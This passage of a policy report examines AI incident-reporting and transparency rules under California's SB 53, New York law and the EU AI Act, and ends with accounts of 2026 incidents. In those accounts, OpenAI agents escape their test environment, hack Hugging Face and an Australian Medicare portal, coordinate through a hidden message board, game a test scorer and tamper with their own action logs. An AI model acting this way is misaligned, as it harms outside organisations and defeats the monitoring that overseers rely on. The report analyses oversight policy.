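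Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. SB 53 doesn't specify what a review involves or give the office a specific power to demand more evidence. Cal OES or the attorney general may then forward the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

The state's public records law doesn't apply to these reports, so a journalist can't use it to get a copy. Legislators said that publishing the reports could endanger people or interfere with the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a working method of attack for a few months, but a weaker one for permanently withholding the company's name and the fact that something went wrong.

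The public would learn of the incident, if at all, from the report that Cal OES sends to the Legislature and the governor in 2028. The report would include it as part of "anonymized and aggregated information" and leave out anything that might compromise trade secrets or security. New York's first annual report is due the same year and must also include any recommendations the New York office has for changing the law.

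No annual report has appeared yet, because California's first is not due until January 2027. The number of incident reports developers have filed is not publicly known either. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, the deputy director in charge of homeland security at Cal OES, how many had been filed. Snow gave no number, and the count at that point may well have been zero. He said that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold for a report.

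### How a total can point to one company

Suppose the law covers five companies and the annual report gives a total of one reported incident. Readers can't tell from that total alone which company reported it, but they do learn that four of the five reported nothing.

The report also says that the incident was of the fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, and that it happened during internal use. The companies' frameworks and system cards show that only B and C let models work for days on in-house research with little supervision, so a reader can narrow the candidates to those two.

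Then somebody remembers a newspaper report from the spring that C had abruptly withdrawn an internal research model for three weeks and wouldn't explain why.

That last clue can be strong evidence. Suppose a company with such an incident has a 50% chance of ending up in a story like this, and a company without one has a 5% chance. If C had the incident, the probability of a story about C and none about B is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. If B had it, the probability of the same coverage is 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. B and C were equally likely before this clue, so the odds are now 19 to 1 that C had the incident, a probability of 95%, even though nobody leaked the confidential report.

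Once the state published the type of incident, B could work out without the newspaper that C was responsible, because B knew it had had no incident itself. The public may guess wrong. If people blame C for an incident that was actually B's, C has no easy way to clear its name.

Statistical agencies have dealt with this problem for decades by withholding figures based on too few firms or people. A common rule for business statistics requires at least three firms to contribute to a figure. With only two, each could subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's. Health agencies often set the minimum higher. The public mortality database of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention hides state and county counts below 10, and the agency that runs Medicare doesn't release counts from 1 to 10. If readers could work out a hidden figure by subtraction, agencies also hide a second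 figure in the table.

Neither state's law sets a minimum count for publishing incident data. If Cal OES adopted a minimum of 10 incidents, it would probably have nothing to publish in most years. A minimum of three companies would be easier to meet, but it would still rule out almost any breakdown by type. New York's list of registered companies is valuable in other ways, but it will make it easier to guess which company had an incident, because readers will know all the candidates.

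Because the laws cover so few companies, the states will find it hard to publish anything informative without identifying one. It would be better to name the company after it has had time to fix the flaw. The usual argument for anonymity is that it encourages people to come forward. That argument is weaker when the law already requires the report, but it still has some force, because the company alone decides whether an incident has "materially" increased the risk, and it will be slower to conclude this if it expects to be named.

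### Staff who report on their employer

An individual employee has a much stronger claim to anonymity than a company does. California gives safety staff two main ways to raise a concern.

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel through which staff can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report. This makes it harder for a middle manager to bury a complaint. But the company still runs the channel, and on a small team the substance of a complaint may reveal who made it.

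The other route is to report to the attorney general or a federal authority. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a safety employee for this or forbid it by contract, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe that there is such a danger or violation. If the employer retaliates, the employee can sue. For example, if a dismissed employee shows that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

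These protections are strong for the people who qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the changes removed contractors. The protections now cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

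An engineer who trains models and discovers something alarming may fall outside that definition, as may an outside tester on a contract. The word "illusion" is a little too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53. The gap is in dangers that break no law. SB 53 protects a safety analyst who reports one to the attorney general, but an engineer would have to find a legal violation to be sure of protection. This is a real weakness, because SB 53 allows a great deal that might be dangerous.

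SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to a recipient on a short list. The list doesn't include newspapers or Cal OES, which receives the company's own reports.

From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the employee reports it has reviewed, again "anonymized and aggregated". Small numbers are a bigger problem here, because a company that saw a single report about deceptive behaviour by a model might recognise its own case and suspect one of perhaps a dozen people. Legislators seem to have foreseen this, since the attorney general must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. Suppressing small counts makes more sense for these reports than for incidents, because an employee who is identified could lose their job. In any case, the summary will show little about companies' internal channels, because companies don't have to tell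 the state how many complaints those channels receive.

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation came within six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation. The case could have become the first test of the rule that a developer must follow its own framework, and could have exposed OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines.

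It is unclear whether the attorney general ever took up the complaint. The watchdog couldn't take it to court, since only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the attorney general also brings the case, and the act gives private parties no right to sue. Enforcement in each state therefore depends on whether the attorney general's office has the time, expertise and willingness to act.

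The fines are also modest. The late amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee's analysis. The new maximum is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large, and a much smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. A company might reasonably fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine.

Still, the accusation against OpenAI shows one way the law can work. The watchdog could compare the company's conduct with its promise because the promise was public. Before 2026, breaking such a promise was mainly an embarrassment, but now it may violate state law.

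Cal OES has taken a softer approach. Snow told the August hearing that his staff had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties after the summer's incidents and had scheduled further meetings. More than seven months after the law took effect, the office was still writing its procedures for responding to serious AI incidents.

### "Trust but verify"

Some critics think laws of this kind create work without making anyone safer. One opponent of the California bill, quoted by the Kiowa County Press, called it "untethered to measurable standards" and complained of "vague disclosure and reporting mandates". Others think the public gets too little information, and CalMatters (2025) reported the objection that the measures "stop short of full public visibility". The two groups want opposite remedies, but both think the documents may contain little useful information.

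The main argument for the laws is that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. Bommasani and colleagues built their 2025 report to California's governor on the principle of "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out how to apply that principle. The Carnegie report argues that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof.

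SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and requires them to disclose what they did. Government bodies then check the claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly argues that disclosure can provide the information that later policy will need.

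Singer and colleagues are not neutral about the idea. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also co-wrote the 2025 report, and contributors to the Carnegie study have since gone to work for Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI. But Singer and colleagues don't claim that SB 53 is sufficient, and they write that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

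In the summer of 2026, AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into the computer systems of real businesses without permission. This was an early test of the law, and its critics were largely right about incident reporting. Snow acknowledged that the state's knowledge of these events came from voluntary disclosures, not legally required ones. Mission Local reported that the public learned the details of the OpenAI case from the company and a group of outside investigators. Bauer-Kahan thought these voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

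These cases were missed mostly because the laws define an incident too narrowly, which is easier to fix than the whole approach. With a broader definition, the cases would have been reported through the same form and portal. Anthropic's representative at the hearing suggested another gap. One of the models in the company's incidents was not a frontier model, so legislators might also need to reconsider the computing threshold.

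The published frameworks have a better record. They give outsiders a fixed text to hold a company to, and the law binds companies that would otherwise publish as little as they could. The requirement adds less for developers such as Anthropic, which already published long system cards and risk reports. The summaries of internal-use risk might be the most valuable part of the law, because they concern models that nobody outside the company can examine, but they are confidential, so the public can't judge their quality.

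Verification is the weakest part of SB 53. Singer and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to check what companies claim, but it is hard to find much of that power in the statute itself. Cal OES receives and reviews documents, but the law doesn't give it inspectors, a right to test models or a right to read the redacted passages. To learn that a statement was false, the attorney general would often depend on a whistleblower in the right job.

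There is now some pressure to change this. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). A lower threshold for incidents would bring Cal OES more reports, but unless the state also gains the power to inspect the evidence behind them, its officials will be relying on whatever short and plain statement the company decides to write.

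## The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives more information than California's officials do. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice send the Office an unredacted report on each of their most capable models, while the public gets a summary at most. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand access to the models themselves.

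The AI Act is binding law. It applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Its strictest rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks.

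The model report and public summary come from the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). Article 55 doesn't mention either. The Code describes one way to comply with the Act, and companies can choose whether to sign it.

### The full report and the public summary

The Code calls the full document a "Safety and Security Model Report". It covers what American developers put in a system card and, like their risk reports, must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable. The company must give the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact only what a national security law requires.

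A company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. It must generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

| Subject | Full report to the AI Office | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Architecture, training, versions, intended behaviour and expected uses, including use in developing other models | No set content |
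| The decision to proceed | Why the risks are acceptable, with what safety margin; what would invalidate that reasoning; how the company decided | No set content |
| Tests | All relevant results, with methods, elicitation and any human baselines; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation | High-level description of the results of the risk assessment |
| Safeguards | The safety and security measures in place | High-level description |
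| Outsiders | Available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason there was no evaluator | No set content |

The full report fills the most important gaps that Reed and colleagues found in model reports. The AI Office gets sample questions, details of elicitation and a statement of what would overturn the company's conclusion, or close equivalents of these. The Office can also ask for more samples, which makes it harder for a company to pick flattering ones.

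The company may remove from the public summary anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code doesn't require it to mark the removals or have anyone check them. Anthropic goes further in its voluntary policy by promising to disclose each redaction.

A company can also avoid publishing a summary in two ways. First, it only has to publish one "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it initially makes that judgment itself. Second, it needs no summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different dangers, score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known feature likely to increase the risk. The company can disregard a small gain in ability if it doesn't materially add to the risk. This second exemption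 is sensible for a cheaper version of an existing model, but outsiders can't check the comparison if the company publishes nothing about it.

### When a company can skip outside evaluation

The Code requires a company to have independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators must know the field, have experience of testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The company has to give them enough access, information and time, and it can't store or analyse their test questions without permission. That last rule addresses the leaking of test questions into training data, which secure enclaves are also meant to prevent.

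A company can skip this step if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for the risk in question. A company can also skip the step if it searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

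The second exception is necessary because few organisations can test a frontier model for dangers such as help with biological weapons. But a company could make the exception easier to use by offering those organisations poor terms. It would be up to the AI Office to notice this, since the company explains the missing evaluation in the full report and has no duty to explain it to the public.

The outsiders also have a narrower job than METR had at Anthropic. They test the model, whereas METR judged whether a company's evidence supported its conclusion. Under the Code, that judgement falls mostly to the AI Office. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety. That is not many people to read long technical reports from every large developer, follow up on incidents and run investigations.

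### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for this, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

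Article 73 of the Act separately requires serious incident reports from providers of high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, exam grading or medical devices. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* summarises the deadlines, which are mostly the same as those in the Code.

| Type of harm | Models with systemic risk (the Code) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
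|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

The row on cybersecurity could matter a great deal for incidents like those in 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems. California's definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the OpenAI case, according to a state official. The Code appears to cover serious break-ins of this kind even when nobody is hurt. But the Act's own definition doesn't mention cybersecurity, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it only has to report break-ins that caused one of the listed harms.

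A company's first report can be incomplete, but the company has to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the reports cover, including the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and a root cause analysis. California and New York ask for a short statement and don't require a follow-up, so the European reports should be much more useful to an investigator. The Commission has published a template for them, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

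Companies must also look for incidents they might otherwise miss, for example by following media reports and giving users a way to report problems. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission wants companies to prepare for this because signs of a coming incident are often scattered and may be overwritten before the company realises what has happened. The law firm adds that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That doesn't guarantee immunity, though, and a company's lawyers will know that the office receiving the report is part of the Commission, which can fine the company.

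### What officials must keep secret

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 55 applies these rules to everything that developers submit under that article. Outside experts on the Commission's scientific panel have signed declarations of confidentiality, according to its *AI scientific panel* page.

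Incident reports are therefore confidential rather than anonymous. The AI Office knows which company had the incident and can ask it questions, but the public may never hear of it. Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires the Commission to publish even the yearly totals that California and New York have promised. Without totals, readers can't guess a company's name from a small number, but they also can't learn how many incidents were reported.

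### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Commission treats the two duties to report incidents separately. Its September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover reports about general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). Reports under Article 73 normally go to a national authority, while reports about general-purpose models go to the AI Office.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

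The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 55 and 73. Article 73 isn't in the postponed part of the Act, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed part, so Article 73 probably has almost nothing to apply to until December 2027. The duties on general-purpose models were not postponed.

The Omnibus did change who receives some reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, such as an OpenAI hiring tool that runs on an OpenAI model, it will usually report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the national authority. This should help investigators, because one office will see failures in both the model and the products built on it.

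### Who signed the Code

The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the list.

A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey the Act. *Article 55* requires it to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission has suggested that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and has warned that the company may receive more requests for information. Meta therefore has to convince the AI Office that it has assessed its models' risks, but it has not committed to publishing a summary, and EU law doesn't require one.

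Signing the Code also doesn't establish that a company complies with the Act. The 2026 amendments state that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption of conformity. A company can use the Code to show how it complies, and the Commission takes Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, but it can still find that the company broke the law. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* therefore overstates the Code's effect when it says that regulators will assume that companies following the Code meet the Act's requirements.

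### Powers in force since August 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that models released from 2 August 2025 had to comply with the AI Act's duties on models immediately, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

The European Commission can now require a company to hand over documents and answer questions. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, source code and the computers it runs on, and for every level of access the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off logging, so the company can't see which questions the evaluators ask.

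This is roughly the access that METR received at Anthropic in autumn 2026, but Anthropic could withdraw that access and did cancel one of METR's checks. By contrast, a company that refuses the Commission can be fined. The Commission also chooses the experts, and it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. That could count against the most experienced groups, since most of them gained their experience by working with developers.

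If the Commission finds a problem, it can tell the company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the conduct in question was legal.

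The Commission must open formal proceedings and send the company its preliminary findings before it can fine the company. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

The rules on secrecy in these proceedings are better than those for public summaries. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and briefly describe each passage it removes. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It can also overrule a valid claim when there is an overriding interest in disclosure. These rules mainly govern what the accused company and other parties to the case can see, and they don't give the public a right to the file.

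The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over products that companies build on their own models. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It must also publish its decisions on breaches and name the company. The implementing regulation has no matching duty for decisions about models. However, it lets the Commission ask which parts of a decision contain secrets, which suggests that the Commission expects to publish these decisions.

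### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission gained its new powers days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* noted. By early September, the Commission had sent its first requests for information. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, didn't name the recipients but said that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

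Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. The requests for information covered external evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 9 October, the scientific panel had held a special meeting on loss of control.

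On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings and fined nobody.

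The inquiries have already achieved something that California's law did not, because officials could reject what the companies volunteered and demand more. But the Commission has published neither its questions nor the answers, so the public knows about the inquiries mainly from journalists and unnamed sources. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society groups were pressing EU leaders to support full enforcement.

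### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

The agents escaped while the companies were testing them, and the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release. Some lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside the Commission's powers. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also found legal experts questioning how far those powers extend.

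The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned testing. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* describes it as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval. An agent that breaks out of a closed test doesn't fit that description well, even if it reaches a real-world service such as Hugging Face.

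The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The Code also treats evaluation as part of a model's entire life cycle. Requiring a company to assess the risks of development would make little sense if everything that happened during development were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which seems to be the same argument.

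Whether the exclusion applies may depend on which models were involved. Tech Policy Press reported that two OpenAI models powered the agent, and OpenAI has said that one was an internal research prototype. If the other was already on sale in the EU, the exclusion wouldn't clearly apply to it, because it covers only testing before release. The companies' position looks strongest for a prototype that never reached the market, but the EU's courts may have to decide.

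The exemption can also produce strange results. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish their models or code on platforms such as Hugging Face may be liable under the Act. If the lawyers are right about the incidents, the Act could cover a researcher who uploads a harmless model to Hugging Face but not a company whose unreleased model breaks into the site.

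### What a reader can check

The Code doesn't prescribe a format for the public summary, so a company can use a system card or risk report if it covers the required points. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would cover much of what is required. Readers can look up the company's risk thresholds in its framework and check whether the safeguards described in the card match the ones promised there. They can also apply the STREAM checklist to the biological tests.

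But they cannot check OpenAI's reason for omitting results from other fields, whereas the AI Office can ask for the scores and for samples of the model's answers.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains far more detail than the Code requires in a summary, but the public version left out the company's estimate that AI had nearly doubled the pace of its research. Readers could not have discovered the omission from the public text. It became known because METR had seen both versions and was free to write about the difference.

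An AI Office official who found the same gap between a full report and its public summary would be less free to speak about it. The official could question the company and perhaps begin an investigation, but Article 78 would make it hard to tell the public the missing figure. The Code also doesn't require the AI Office to confirm that it has compared the two versions, or even that it has received the full one. Readers can therefore check a summary against the company's promises and later events, but they can't find out whether it fairly represents the full report.

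## The rogue-agent incidents of 2026

Between April and August 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing reached the systems of outside companies and public bodies without permission. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The incidents are the best test so far of the rules on incident reporting, and the rules worked poorly. The public learned of each case below from the developer or the victim, and no American law clearly required either to disclose it.

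### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face gave the first public account in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company wrote that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and that it did not know which model had powered the attack. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI learned of the breach from that post. On 17 July, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity by agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face about them on 20 July. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these during its response, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI therefore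 found out that it was the attacker when it warned Hugging Face, which Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picked out as a favourite detail. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to discover what its agents were doing. According to its technical report, published on 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages on a shared server and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline and told its supplier, JFrog, about the flaw the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. They broke into Hugging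 Face between 11 and 13 July.

In a July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services and said it was notifying the owners directly. It later named Hugging Face, JFrog and the cloud company Modal. The agents had taken over an application belonging to one of Modal's customers. OpenAI called another affected company "Organization 1". Readers can compare OpenAI's version of events with Hugging Face's, but they can't ask Organization 1 for its version because they don't know which company it is.

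Outsiders checked one part of the account. According to the summary reproduced by beSpacific (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment from OpenAI, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a page from Argentina's defence university, UNDEF.

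Their review changed OpenAI's July explanation that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the reviewers found the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept the answers as legitimately earned. They also ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. This is more serious than stealing answers because it affects anybody who relies on those logs, including investigators.

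The review had a narrow scope that excluded the events of May and June, the later damage to OpenAI's own network, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. It also excluded checking the claims in OpenAI's own report, which METR (2026) did not see before publication. OpenAI could redact the text of the review, although the reviewers stated that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after feedback from the company.

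The public has only OpenAI's explanation of why nobody stopped the tests, even though staff had seen the message board weeks earlier. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response didn't know what the agents' communication meant. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. The report is almost all prose, while Hugging Face's post-mortem includes code and evidence from its systems.

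### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Officials in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, said the breach did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The wording of SB 53 makes that conclusion easy to reach. Nobody stole a model's weights, and nobody died or was injured, so the categories for theft and loss of control don't apply. The breach also fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

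The category for deception is a closer call. Tampering with logs looks like an attempt to deceive the developer's monitoring. The law exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym measures hacking skill, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply. The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and officials could reasonably hold that breaking into an AI platform to fool a test scorer is weak evidence of a risk of mass death. But in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability that could allow a real loss of control. A Cal OES official gave the state's view at the hearing on 10 August, more than two weeks before the reviewers published what they knew about the logs.

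Other American laws may give a developer no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it sees in a test. The Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reviews these laws. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety.

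### The Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to find how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria.

Nobody in the Australian government noticed. OpenAI found the incident in its stored records while checking its models' past behaviour after the Hugging Face breach, and its security team had written it up internally by 12 August. The company told Australia on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament:

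- At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that takes security tips from the public.
- Staff first saw the email at 2.12 p.m. the next day, a Friday, during a daily check of the inbox.
- They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, 15 September.
- The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived.

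Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and complained about both the delay and the choice of inbox. The agency's slow start was partly its own fault, but the form of OpenAI's message probably contributed. The message described a "security vulnerability" and explained how one of OpenAI's models had made the server carry out instructions. Agency staff handled it as a tip about a flaw that they had to verify, but the more urgent news was that the model had already used the flaw.

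The accounts also differ. In its private email, OpenAI wrote that the model had created a small test file on the server and that there was no evidence it had accessed credentials. Two weeks later, Albanese said that the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) treated this as an allegation that OpenAI's published account did not support, because that account mentioned only aggregate statistics and file names. However, OpenAI had already acknowledged the test file in the email. By 20 October, OpenAI said that the model had run commands, saved files and obtained credentials, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Nobody has reported evidence that the agent reached patients' records, and OpenAI and the government agree on that point.

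Australia has no dedicated AI safety law that could have required a report, though the government hopes to introduce one in 2027. SB 53 wouldn't have helped either, because the breach injured nobody. Even if that law had required a report, the developer would have sent it to officials in California, who have no duty to pass it on to a foreign victim.

The government examined the evidence itself, as METR and Redwood did in the Hugging Face case. Its forensic investigation was still under way in late October. On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which are the fullest outside record of who knew what in any of these cases. They were released through ordinary parliamentary procedure, not under an AI reporting rule. They don't show whether the agent got into anything else. In September, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI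 hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might be affected.

### Anthropic's models in three companies and a visa system

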